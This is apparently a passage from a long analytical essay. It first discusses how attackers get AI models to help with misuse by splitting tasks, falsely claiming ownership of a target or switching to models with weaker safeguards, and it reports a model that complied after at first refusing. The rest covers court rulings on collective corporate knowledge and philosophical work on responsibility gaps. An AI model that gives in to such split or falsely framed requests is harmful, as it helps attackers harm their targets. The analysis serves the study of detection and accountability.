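Published cases probably understate how common decomposition attacks are, because providers can't report attacks they don't detect, and splitting a task is meant to avoid detection. For illustration, suppose that 1,000 attackers split their tasks and another 1,000 lie about their purpose, and that providers catch 5% of the first group and 50% of the second. The known cases would then be 50 split tasks and 500 lies, so splitting would seem to account for about 9% of attacks when the true share was half.

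The choice of cases for publication may have the opposite effect. Anthropic states that its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. An elaborate operation with a dozen agents is more likely to appear in such a report than one person getting a model to write a phishing email.

The Talos sample has its own bias because it consists of people who left their logs where strangers could find them. Attackers who are careless with their files may also be careless in how they approach a model. More disciplined attackers, whose logs Talos is less likely to have, may split their tasks more often.

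The firms also have an interest in how readers interpret the cases. Anthropic sells AI models and wants a reputation for careful oversight, and its report on the espionage campaign recommends AI for cyber defence. Cisco sells security products, and Biasini advised companies to build their own safeguards rather than trust the models'. These interests don't make the reports false. Both firms have access to evidence that almost nobody else has, and it is natural for them to publish it.

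Some of the most credible passages are those that go against the publisher's interests. Anthropic admits that in one surveillance case Claude correctly refused a request but gave in when the user tried again, and that in another it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Klein's remarks about how much human work the espionage campaign required also made the story less dramatic.

However, threat reports have no control group. Anthropic tries to assess uplift by considering the speed, scale and depth that an attacker gained from AI, but it can't rerun the attack without Claude. A report can show that an attacker split a task and that the attack succeeded, but not that it would have failed if the attacker had asked for everything at once.

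### Real attackers and laboratory attackers

Researchers who study decomposition attacks usually choose tasks that models refuse. Many of the attackers in the Talos logs did not need to split their tasks, because falsely claiming ownership was enough to get help. In this respect, the logs are closer to the results of Mai and colleagues, who also found that models helped more when given an innocent-sounding purpose.

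Splitting could still matter. If providers began to demand proof that a user owns a website, false claims would work less often and attackers would have more reason to divide their tasks. But many might switch models first, since this takes less skill. Anthropic describes a bird flu researcher whom its filters had effectively confined to its weakest models. It also found that Zhipu employees tried and failed to copy the security skills of its well-protected Fable model, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

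The findings from logs and experiments are more consistent on skill. Talos found that what attackers could achieve depended largely on their existing knowledge. Novices produced tools that technically worked but that they couldn't improve, while experienced operators built highly effective systems. In experiments, too, some weak models gained almost nothing from a frontier model's help because they couldn't write useful queries or apply the answers.

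Real attackers also seem to leave more evidence in one place than the simulated ones do. The procurement manager put the purpose in writing, and the espionage group had Claude keep detailed notes on the entire attack. The notes let the group resume work after an interruption and hand it over to other operators, so keeping them wasn't necessarily careless. An agent that knows nothing about the wider task can't pick up or hand over work this way, and in *Magnet*'s experiments some split tasks failed because a later session lacked information from an earlier one. An attacker who wants an agent to work for days with little supervision therefore has a practical reason to tell it more than a cautious attacker would.

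## Court rulings on adding up what a company's employees know

Judges had to decide what a company knows long before AI providers had the pieces of split tasks in their records. In cases involving a bank, a government contractor and a nursing home, prosecutors or government lawyers wanted to hold the company responsible for information scattered among its staff. Some judges have applied the collective knowledge doctrine, which adds up what a company's employees know. Others think the doctrine punishes companies for ordinary disorganization.

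### Whose mind counts as the company's

Most serious offences require mens rea, a mental state such as knowledge or intent. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have a mind of its own. Courts have generally avoided the question by attributing particular people's mental states to the company, though they differ on which people count.

Under a doctrine called respondeat superior, American federal courts can attribute what almost any employee knows to the company. The employee need not be senior, but must have acted within the authority of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), an assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates for a sugar company, and the Supreme Court upheld the railway's conviction. Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay on corporate crime, quotes the ruling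 that the law may charge companies with "the knowledge and purposes of their agents".

English courts took a much narrower view. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the marked-down packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds did not count as Tesco itself for this purpose. Only the people at the top, the company's "directing mind and will", could make it guilty, so Tesco could blame the manager and rely on the precautions it had taken.

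Both approaches require one person who has the whole mental state. In Elliott's example, one employee of a tax preparation firm files a return without realising it contains false information, while another employee knows the information is false but is out sick that day. Neither has knowingly filed a false return, so there is no guilty mind to attribute to the firm. The collective knowledge doctrine would let a court combine the first employee's act with the second employee's knowledge. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the firm arranged its work this way to avoid the law or was just unlucky.

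### Thirty-one visits to a bank

The leading American case concerns transactions split into unremarkable parts. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Judge Bownes's opinion in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987) describes a regular customer who withdrew more than that on 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984. Each time, the customer wrote two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and handed them all to a single teller, who recorded them as separate items but paid out the money in one lump sum. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

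The bank argued that the rules had not given it fair warning that it had to report several small cheques. The appeals court disagreed, because the regulations defined a transaction as a physical transfer of currency from one person to another. On each visit one teller had given one customer more than $10,000, so the number of cheques made no difference.

The bank's knowledge was harder to establish. Prosecutors had charged the bank, the customer and two former head tellers. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge against all four, and the jury acquitted the three individuals of the remaining charges but convicted the bank on 31 counts.

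The judge had given the jury two ways to find that the bank knew about its duty to report. The first was ordinary respondeat superior, under which the bank knew whatever any one employee had learned on the job. The second treated the bank as an institution, so that "its knowledge is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

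The bank objected that the jury instruction invited jurors to convict it for having a poor communications network. The appeals court replied that large companies routinely divide information among their staff, and that a company can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had enough of it to grasp its importance. The court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", relying largely on cases about trucking companies.

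A conviction required wilfulness as well as knowledge, and the judge defined wilfulness as an intentional failure to obey the law. The jury could again find it in two ways, either because an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or because the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. To assess indifference, the jury was to consider how the bank informed its staff about the law, checked that they followed it and responded to signs of trouble. Nothing in the instruction allowed the jury to combine several employees' innocent mistakes into a bad intention.

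There was a good deal of evidence on both points. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because the person was "a good customer". Employees suspected that the customer was a bookmaker avoiding the reporting rules. In May 1983, the bank instructed its branch managers and head tellers in a memo to add up a customer's transactions over a day. In August 1984, law enforcement officers told the branch directly that the withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had about a week to report the last withdrawal on time but did not do so.

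The reporting law also added up the bank's failures to report. At the time of the indictment, the maximum fine for one unreported transaction was $1,000, but if the failures formed a pattern involving more than $100,000 in twelve months, each became a felony with a maximum fine of $500,000. Thirty-one failures could therefore have cost the bank up to $15.5 million as part of a pattern, compared with $31,000 in isolation. The actual fine was far below $15.5 million.

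### Whether the doctrine was needed

Later accounts tend to make the case fit the doctrine better than it does. According to the appeals court, the customer always dealt with one teller, who had all the cheques and counted out all the cash. Elliott, for example, writes instead that the customer used different tellers, so none of them knew the total. The instruction allowed the jury to combine different employees' knowledge only to establish that the bank knew of the reporting requirement, and there was evidence that several employees each knew that requirement themselves.

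The jury didn't explain its verdict, so nobody can tell whether it added up what different employees knew. It may have believed the testimony about the head teller, even though it acquitted the teller of helping the bank commit the offence. It may also have concluded that the bank as a whole didn't care.

Hagemann and Grinstein (1997), in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge*, argue that the broad doctrine is largely a myth. In Elliott's summary, they call it "a frightening bedtime story" that could easily cover innocent conduct. They read the Boston case and its predecessors as cases of wilful blindness, in which courts convicted companies for deliberately avoiding knowledge that would make them guilty, not for having information innocently scattered among employees.

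The facts of the bank case support this reading fairly well, but the appeals court's language doesn't. The court wrote that it is irrelevant whether employees in one part of an operation know what those in another are doing, and it didn't limit this to companies that keep employees apart on purpose.

Elliott thinks the wilful blindness theory is also contradictory. The employees already have the information, so the theory has to treat the company as both knowing exactly what it is doing wrong and avoiding that knowledge. This objection is probably weaker than it looks, because a person can know every figure on a pile of receipts and still avoid adding them up for fear of the total. A company can do the same if its managers make sure nobody compares two departments' records.

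### Counting split transactions as one

In the Bank of New England case, all the cheques arrived together. Other customers had split their cash more carefully, and before 1987 the courts had trouble deciding how far a bank's duty to report went. The table shows some of the decisions Bownes discusses.

| How the customer divided the cash | Did the bank have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Two $9,000 cashier's cheques, bought together at one bank | Yes |
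| Small deposits into different accounts at one institution on one day | Yes |
| Cheques bought at different branches of one bank on one day | Yes |
| Cheques bought at one bank on one day, by the customer and several helpers at different times | No |
| Six cheques from six banks over three days, $50,000 in total | No |
| Fourteen cheques of about $9,900 from 14 institutions | No |

The law could do less when the pieces were further apart. In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), the same appeals court had overturned the conviction of a customer who bought $25,000 of cheques from one bank on a single day and another $75,000 on nine other days. It held that customers had no duty to tell the bank what they were doing, and that the bank had committed no crime because it didn't know the customer was splitting the transactions to avoid a report.

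The government closed some of the gaps with a rule published in April 1987, while the Bank of New England's appeal was pending. It requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. The rule covers a customer who visits three branches in one morning, but not someone who spreads the cash over several days or several banks. It reduces disputes about what a bank knows but can't eliminate them, because it applies only if the bank "has knowledge" that the transactions belong together.

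In 1986 Congress separately made it an offence for customers to break up transactions to evade the reporting requirement, which is known as structuring. The offence is now in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code. It applies to the customer, the one participant certain to know the whole plan, and doesn't depend on what any bank knows, so using 14 banks is no protection.

But prosecutors still had to prove what that participant was thinking. The defendant in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction 5–4 because the law punished only wilful violations and the jury had not been required to find that he knew structuring was illegal. People may have lawful reasons for avoiding a report, such as privacy. Later that year, Congress removed the wilfulness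 requirement for structuring. Prosecutors must still prove that a defendant knew about the reporting duty and meant to evade it, but no longer that the defendant knew this was a crime.

Banks must also report customers whom they suspect of structuring. This is harder than calculating a total, because someone, or some system, has to notice a pattern among transactions that are individually lawful. Banking law has the advantage that every transaction is in dollars, so a bank can add up a dozen withdrawals and compare the total with $10,000. There is no comparable figure for a letter, a letterhead and a mailing list.

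### Holding the facts and drawing the conclusion

Diamantis's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* uses a bank example to show that the doctrine has two versions, which courts and scholars often confuse. A teller at one branch knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, and a teller at another branch knows that a customer withdrew $5,500 there. The same customer made both withdrawals. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. Does the bank know that it has to file a report?

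In the weak version of the doctrine, the bank knows each of the three facts and nothing more. If K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the sets of facts known to the three employees, the bank's knowledge is

K(bank) = K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ K₃

where ∪ means everything that is in at least one of the sets. The statement "this customer's withdrawals must be reported" is in none of them, so the bank doesn't know it. Diamantis calls this version toothless, because the fact that matters in court is usually the one that nobody has worked out.

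In the strong version, the bank also knows what follows from the three facts:

K(bank) = Cn(K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ K₃)

where Cn stands for all the consequences of the combined set. Someone only has to add $5,500 to $5,500 and compare the result with $10,000, so it seems reasonable to say that the bank knew, or as good as knew.

Infinitely many things follow from any set of facts. Somebody looking at an unsolved sudoku has all the information needed to fill it in but doesn't know the solution until they work it out. If the law treated a company as knowing everything that follows from what its employees know, the company would know things that no one could have discovered in a lifetime. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and nobody thinks companies have it. Judges who apply the strong version must therefore choose where to stop, and Diamantis suspects that some don't notice they are choosing,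 because they recite the weak version first.

Even in this example, the two withdrawals can be added together only if the same person made both, and neither teller knows that. If both came from one account, the bank's computers could match them immediately, but if the customer had opened two accounts under different names, someone at the bank would have to notice the connection and investigate. The employees know the same things in both cases, but reaching the conclusion takes much more work in the second.

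Individuals also fail to draw conclusions from what they know. Courts usually consider only what the person actually realised, or whether they deliberately avoided finding out. For companies, Diamantis proposes considering how much it would have cost to set up a system that collected the facts, drew the conclusion and alerted an employee, and how common such systems are among similar companies. A bank that couldn't add up one account's withdrawals across two branches would do badly on both factors, because the system is cheap and its competitors have one. The same bank could more plausibly say that it didn't know about two accounts under false names.

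This gives courts something definite to examine, but it also moves the meaning of "know" towards "should have known". A company that failed to buy a cheap and common system has been careless, and many offences deliberately exclude carelessness. The second factor could also reward an industry for staying ignorant. If no bank compared its branches' records, none would be doing less than its peers, although the banks might still be faulted if the system were cheap enough.

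Elliott makes a similar proposal. A court would ask whether the company's internal controls could take in the information that the law required it to act on, instead of asking what the company knew. Elliott applies this to the Bank of New England and concludes that its reporting rules were too crude to recognise split transactions. The trial evidence points to a different failure, which is that staff didn't add up a customer's transactions even though the bank's memo, its branch manual and the back of the report form all contained instructions to do so. A court using Elliott's test would therefore have to examine how employees applied the rules in practice, as Elliott accepts.

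### A contractor with a conflict of interest

Judge Tatel's opinion in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case, is the strongest judicial rejection of adding up what a company's employees know. The company, SAIC, advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive materials. It had promised to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, but it hadn't told the commission that it was also working for two companies involved in recycling such materials from a government site in Tennessee.

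The government sued SAIC under the False Claims Act, which penalises those who knowingly submit false claims for payment. The trial judge told the jury to combine what SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found against SAIC on 60 claims for payment and 17 false statements. The Act tripled the damages of almost $2 million, and penalties brought the judgment to about $6.5 million.

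The appeals court ordered a new trial on these claims. It said the instruction would have let the jury find SAIC liable even if nobody in the company knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The False Claims Act covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Congress chose these terms to catch managers who avoid bad news without punishing honest mistakes. In the court's view, combining what different employees knew allowed the jury to hold the company liable for mere negligence.

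In SAIC's case, if one employee knew about the government contract and another knew about the work in Tennessee, putting the two facts together would not have settled whether there was a conflict, because SAIC argued that the Tennessee site was outside the commission's authority. Somebody would also have had to realise that the recycled material would come under that authority once it left the site and went on sale. Reasonable employees could have differed on that legal judgement, which is much harder than adding two withdrawals.

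The government relied on the Bank of New England's case, but the court declined to follow it for two reasons. First, the wrongful intent in the bank case had depended on specific employees, whereas the SAIC jury could have used employees' pooled knowledge as a substitute for anyone's guilty mind. Second, the bank ruling was meant to stop companies from escaping liability by dividing up information, and the False Claims Act already addressed that problem. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness.

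The two decisions are therefore closer than their language suggests. A company that keeps its departments apart so that nobody will notice a problem could be held liable under either. If employees simply failed to share what they knew, the company is not liable under the SAIC decision. Under the Bank of New England decision, the company has the knowledge, but the jury in that case also had to find wilfulness, so a purely innocent failure should not have led to a conviction. The difference matters most for offences whose only mental requirement is knowledge.

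SAIC won only in part. The court thought a jury could have found that some individual employees knew about both the contract and the other work, in which case the government didn't need to combine what different employees knew. It also upheld the verdict that SAIC had broken its contract, for which the jury had awarded $78.

### The missing bracelet

Prosecutors have tried to add up more than employees' knowledge. Justice Cowin's opinion in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010) concerns the death of a nursing home resident in Massachusetts. She had dementia and had tried several times to leave through the front doors in a wheelchair. A doctor had ordered that she always wear a bracelet that would set off an alarm and lock the doors if she came near them. In April 2004 she left without the bracelet, fell down the front steps and died.

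According to the evidence the prosecutors expected to present, several people had contributed to the accident. The director of nursing had asked an administrative employee to "clean up" the residents' treatment sheets, and the employee misunderstood and deleted the order for the bracelet. Two nurses were supposed to check the sheets independently every month. Both checked in February and missed the deletion, only one checked in March, and nobody checked in April. On the night before the accident, the unit was short-staffed, and a substitute nurse who had never met the resident relied on the sheet.

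The prosecutors charged the company, but none of its employees, with involuntary manslaughter. They proposed to prove the charge by combining what the employees knew and did. In Massachusetts, involuntary manslaughter requires wanton or reckless conduct, which means deliberately acting or failing to act in disregard of a high likelihood of serious harm. Even gross negligence isn't enough. The state's highest court held that several employees' negligence could not add up to recklessness by the company, and that at least one employee had to be reckless.

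The court was less hostile to adding up employees' knowledge. It noted that Massachusetts courts had allowed this in civil cases but had refused to create a mental state by combining the actions of employees who didn't have it. It explained the Bank of New England's case the same way. The offence there was a breach of a federal regulation, and the mental state it required was little more than knowledge.

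There is a reasonable argument for treating knowledge and recklessness differently. A fact doesn't change when one employee passes it to another, and a company can usually arrange for its staff to share facts that matter. Treating the company as knowing what is in its own files gives it a reason to do so. Recklessness depends on how a person acts given what that same person realises. The regular nurses realised that the resident needed the bracelet but were off duty, and the substitute who was on duty didn't know about it. Combining them produces an imaginary nurse who knew of the danger and ignored it, which no real nurse did. Another careless colleague would have made the accident more likely without bringing anyone closer to recklessness.

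The distinction is harder to maintain in fraud cases. Knowing that a statement is false is usually what makes it fraud rather than a mistake. Because that knowledge is most of what makes the act wrong, adding up what employees know comes close to adding up guilt. This may explain why judges have accepted the doctrine more easily for failures to report or to follow safety rules than for fraud.

The ruling also has a drawback. A nursing home that is short of staff and skips its monthly checks may be more dangerous than any one of its employees, but under this decision it can't be guilty of manslaughter unless somebody in it was reckless. Prosecutors therefore need to find a manager who saw the failures and let them continue. In this case, a nursing supervisor was a possible candidate. Some employees testified that they had told her about the deletions, though she denied knowing about them when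 she checked the sheets. An earlier judge had ruled that the case could proceed on her conduct alone.

### Inferring that somebody knew

A rule that requires one guilty person may not require anyone to identify that person. Judge Posner wrote the opinion in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (2008), in which investors accused a maker of telecommunications equipment of fraud. Tellabs had announced that its main product was "still going strong" and that demand for its successor was very strong. The investors alleged that the company was sending customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of the old product that they hadn't ordered, and that it hadn't shipped any of the new one. The share price fell from a peak of $67 to just under $16.

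To bring the case to trial, the investors had to describe facts that supported a strong inference that the company knew its statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. Tellabs suggested innocent explanations, but the court found it very hard to believe that no senior manager involved in the statements knew the truth about the company's two most important products.

Posner compared this to a hypothetical announcement by General Motors that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Officials who knew enough about the company to know that the statement was false would have had to approve it, so an investor could reasonably conclude that somebody lied, even without being able to say who.

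This helps accusers a good deal, because outsiders can rarely find out who approved a press release. But the inference is still that at least one person, as yet unnamed, had the whole guilty state of mind, so it doesn't add up what different employees knew. Posner expressly rejected the broader idea that a company's state of mind is the combined knowledge of its staff. If a clerk accidentally overstated the earnings and executives repeated the figure in good faith, the company would not have committed fraud, even if the executives had been careless.

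The inference works when the truth is so large or so central that the people in charge must have known it, but it works badly when the evidence consists of small facts in different departments. Nobody at General Motors could have overlooked a million missing sales, but a bank's managers could easily overlook two withdrawals of $5,500. The Tellabs ruling also concerned only whether the case could go ahead, so the court assumed the investors' account was true.

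### How widely courts accept the doctrine

Published accounts disagree about how widely courts have adopted the doctrine. Elliott writes that most federal appeals courts have adopted it but rarely apply it. Diamantis writes that few courts have adopted it in more than thirty years. The court in SAIC's case knew of no appeals court that had applied it to the False Claims Act. *Whose Mind Is It Anyway* (2010), a review of securities cases by the law firm Arnold & Porter, found that no federal appeals court had upheld a broad version of the doctrine for securities fraud.

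Writers probably contradict each other partly because they count different things. A court that attributes each employee's knowledge to the company has accepted the weak version, and few judges would object to that. Far fewer courts have held a company liable because of a conclusion that none of its employees had drawn. The subject matter and the stage of the case also matter. In the litigation over the telephone company WorldCom's collapse, for instance, a trial court in New York was willing to attribute a mental state to a company on the basis of collective knowledge and intent.

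The doctrine survives in criminal law. In 2016, after a fatal gas explosion, a jury convicted the Californian utility PG&E of violating pipeline safety rules. Diamantis quotes the lawyer Steve Solow, who described it as the first case in decades in which a court held a company liable for a knowing and wilful offence on a theory of collective intent. The long gap gives little reason to think that prosecutors find the doctrine easy to use or often need it.

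### Senior managers and corporate culture

The UK has tried to make companies easier to convict without adding up what their employees know. Large companies were hard to prosecute under the rule in *Tesco v Nattrass* because the few people at the top seldom committed the offence themselves. As HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains, Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes from 26 December 2023, so that an offence by a senior manager could make the company guilty too. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended this to every kind of offence. It has been in force since 29 June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026).

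Whether someone is a senior manager depends on what they do, not their title. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the test as covering people who play a significant part in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, and people who actually manage those activities. The manager must have committed the offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the prosecution doesn't have to show that the organisation authorised or knew about the conduct. Osborne Clarke adds that a good compliance programme is no defence, and that a company can be liable even if it was the victim of its own manager's crime. The older common-law rule also remains available.

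This is a considerable expansion, but it still does not let prosecutors combine what different employees know, because one senior manager must have committed the whole offence. If three departments each have a third of the relevant facts and their managers never compare them, there is no manager whose offence section 250 could attribute to the company. The section would probably not have covered the Bank of New England's head tellers, since a head teller at one branch is unlikely to run a substantial part of a bank. American law would readily attribute the head teller's knowledge to the bank.

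Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 went further. It applies when a company has expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted an offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or through the company's culture, which the code defines to include its attitudes, policies, rules and practices. They need only show that the culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Even if a company's manual tells staff to report large withdrawals, a court can consider what happened to employees who reported a good customer. The "flagrant organizational indifference" in the Bank of New England's case is a similar idea, but it came from a judge's jury instruction rather than a statute.

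The Australian code also allows courts to add up conduct, but only for offences that require negligence. A court can find a company negligent by combining the acts of any number of employees, even if no single employee was negligent. The nursing home's deleted order, missed checks and short-staffed unit would fit this description well, but they would not amount to recklessness. To establish that, a prosecutor would have to prove that the board or a senior manager was reckless, or that the home's culture had encouraged or tolerated this way of working.

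## Philosophical arguments on whether responsibility can be added up

When several people's small mistakes lead to a death, it seems wrong to blame any one of them for all of it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. People usually blame whoever was in charge or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether they had done it willingly.

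The responsibility assigned to individuals may add up to less than the harm seems to call for. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, retells the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 with the loss of almost 200 lives. An inquiry found that the company had terrible safety procedures, but after complicated legal proceedings, nobody bore a share of responsibility that seemed to fit the disaster. List calls this kind of shortfall a responsibility gap. He uses Johannes Himmelreich's definition, in which a gap exists when harm is done by something that can act but that people don't treat as responsible, nobody else is fully responsible for the harm, and a normal person who did the same thing would have been responsible.

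List warns against blaming the company itself just because that would be a convenient way to close the gap. A hurricane also causes damage for which nobody is to blame, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. Anyone who wants to blame a group has to show that it is the kind of thing that can deserve blame. A well-known argument that some groups can deserve blame begins with a vote.

### Three judges and a contract

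List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe a three-judge court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
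| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In this example of the discursive dilemma, each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because a different pair of judges makes up each majority. Judges 1 and 3 think the contract was valid, judges 2 and 3 think there was a breach, and only judge 3 thinks both. The defendant wins if the court counts the votes in the last column, but loses if the court settles the first two questions and draws the conclusion from them.

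List and Pettit's other example is more extreme. Employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if, and only if, the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss. Each of three employees answers yes to two of these questions and no to one, and each rejects a different question. Every question therefore gets two yes votes out of three, although all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If the company follows the majority on each question, it gives up the pay rise against everybody's judgement.

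List and Pettit prove that the same problem affects any procedure that resembles majority voting in certain respects. A group that wants to guarantee consistent views can't always settle each question by a vote on that question alone. Sometimes it has to overrule a majority, though it can choose which one. The court, for instance, could keep the verdict that most judges favour and give up one of the premises.

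The questions can come up at different meetings. Suppose the members of a political party vote in January to promise lower taxes and in June to promise more spending on defence. In September they have to decide whether to cut other spending, and their earlier votes limit which answers make sense. If the party wants voters to take it seriously, it may have to commit to cuts that most of its members oppose.

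Philosophers use such cases to argue that a group can hold attitudes that its members do not. The company acts as if the sacrifice were worthwhile, though no employee believes that it is. Someone trying to predict what the company will do would learn more from how it makes decisions than from asking the employees about the pay rise. A sceptic could reply that the "company's view" is only the result of a rule that the employees chose to follow. The examples don't refute this, so the argument needs another reason to treat the group as more than its members and their rules.

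### What a group needs to be an agent

List thinks we have reason, at least provisionally, to believe that group agents are real, because social scientists can't explain how some organisations behave without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. Economists treat firms as pursuing profit, and international relations scholars treat states as strategic players. He thinks this is the same kind of reason physicists have for believing in gravity, which they need to explain what they observe.

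This argument covers only groups that are organised in the right way. It doesn't cover the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because treating them as one agent wouldn't help anyone understand them better. It also doesn't cover groups that merely cooperate. Workers on strike or villagers building something together may share intentions and produce a joint result, but in List's view the agents are still the individual people.

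According to List, an agent must have a representation of how things are, goals, and the ability to act on both. Many animals and robots meet these conditions, but nobody blames them as they would a person. To be fit for blame, an agent must also be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond to that judgement. It must control the choice and have the information needed to assess it, or reasonable access to that information. List thinks a well-organised company can meet all these conditions. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, so outsiders can object to its actions and get it to justify itself or change course.

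The claim that individual blame sometimes falls short is harder to assess, because there is no unit for measuring the shortfall. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds may hit nobody or kill five people, so the harm can be out of proportion to the fault even when only one person is at fault. Himmelreich's definition deals with part of this problem by comparing the group with a single person who did the same thing. But one person who ran every part of a ferry company would have known about every failure in it. That person resembles the imaginary nurse in the Massachusetts case, who combined what several real nurses knew at different times. The comparison is fair only if the company could have brought the facts together, which is presumably why List's condition about access to information matters.

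*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that holding corporations morally responsible achieves nothing useful that people couldn't achieve without it, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

### Responsibility voids

Pettit concluded from the discursive dilemma that a group can be responsible for a decision even when none of its members is. He worried that people would exploit this by organising themselves so that nobody could be blamed. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees examined the idea in a 2011 paper, *Responsibility Voids*. A responsibility void is an outcome that several people produce together but for which none of them is responsible.

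Whether voids exist depends on what makes an individual responsible. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) sets three conditions. The person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong, so a sleepwalker isn't responsible for making a mess. The person's conduct must have helped cause the outcome. The person must also have had a reasonable way to avoid contributing to it, which excuses a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking death.

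A person can meet the condition about causes even if the outcome would have happened without them. Suppose a committee of three unanimously approves a plan that needed only two votes. Each member can truthfully say that the plan would have passed without their vote. Braham and van Hees count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any two of the votes form such a set, and both are necessary to it, so all three members helped cause the approval.

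Nor does a person need to have been able to prevent the outcome. Let p(s) be the probability, before anyone acts, that a person who chooses s will be one of the causes. The person had a way to avoid contributing if there was a reasonable alternative s′ with

p(s′) < p(s)

In the pay example, every employee could have voted in a way that made them less likely to contribute to the sacrifice. The employee who thought the protection useless voted yes on the danger and on the cost, but could have voted no on all three questions. The same is true of the other two, so all three are responsible and there is no responsibility void.

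This solution requires people to vote against their honest opinion on one question to get the result they want on another. Employees deciding their own pay might reasonably do that, but a judge who voted that a contract was invalid while believing it valid would be abusing the office. If such votes are morally forbidden, the void returns as what Braham and van Hees call a normative void. They also describe epistemic voids, in which everyone has a false but justified belief about the situation and so sees no chance of contributing to the outcome.

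A 2011 analysis, quoted in *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021), found the conditions for responsibility voids "so restrictive as to reduce the philosophical or institutional significance" that others had seen in them. Duijf and Van De Putte agree that the discursive dilemma produces no void if insincere voting is acceptable, but they prove that some other procedures can produce one even then. In the pay example, a no vote can never help the sacrifice go through, so an opponent always knows how to vote. But a committee might invite a job candidate who meets every criterion, reject one who meets none, and discuss everyone else at length. A member who wants to avoid the discussion would need to know how the others will vote to tell whether a yes or a no is more likely to prevent it.

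Braham and van Hees later acknowledged that their reassuring arguments about voids are not very convincing outside committees. In their example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Both places were equally likely, so neither friend could have done anything to improve their chances, and neither is responsible for the missed meeting. The missed meeting does little harm, but Braham and van Hees also cite an argument that a coordination failure among Indian sharecroppers is one source of poverty. They leave open how often such failures have serious consequences.

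In a 2018 paper, they prove that a procedure that never produces voids must sometimes make people responsible for different features of the same outcome, unless one person can force any outcome regardless of what the others do. Suppose that a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. Ben and Alice work in the same field, and Charlie works in another. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of field but not for the appointment of a man, and the member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the appointment of a man but not for the choice of field. The chair is responsible for both. Adding up their responsibility would be difficult because they are responsible for different things.

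### Looking for individual faults

Thompson returned to the problem more than thirty years later in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). Thompson accepts that organisations can sometimes be held responsible, but objects to blaming only the organisation. Thompson argues that this treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever they did, and that individuals will bear many of the consequences anyway.

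Thompson thinks investigators often stop looking for responsible individuals too soon because they describe the outcome too broadly. Perhaps no one person caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but somebody may well have skipped a particular safety check. Ignorance can also be a weak excuse. An executive may not have foreseen that a particular drilling team would ignore a procedure, but some kinds of failure are so common that any competent executive should expect them and take precautions. On this view, a manager who never asked how the pieces of a project fitted together can be at fault for not knowing.

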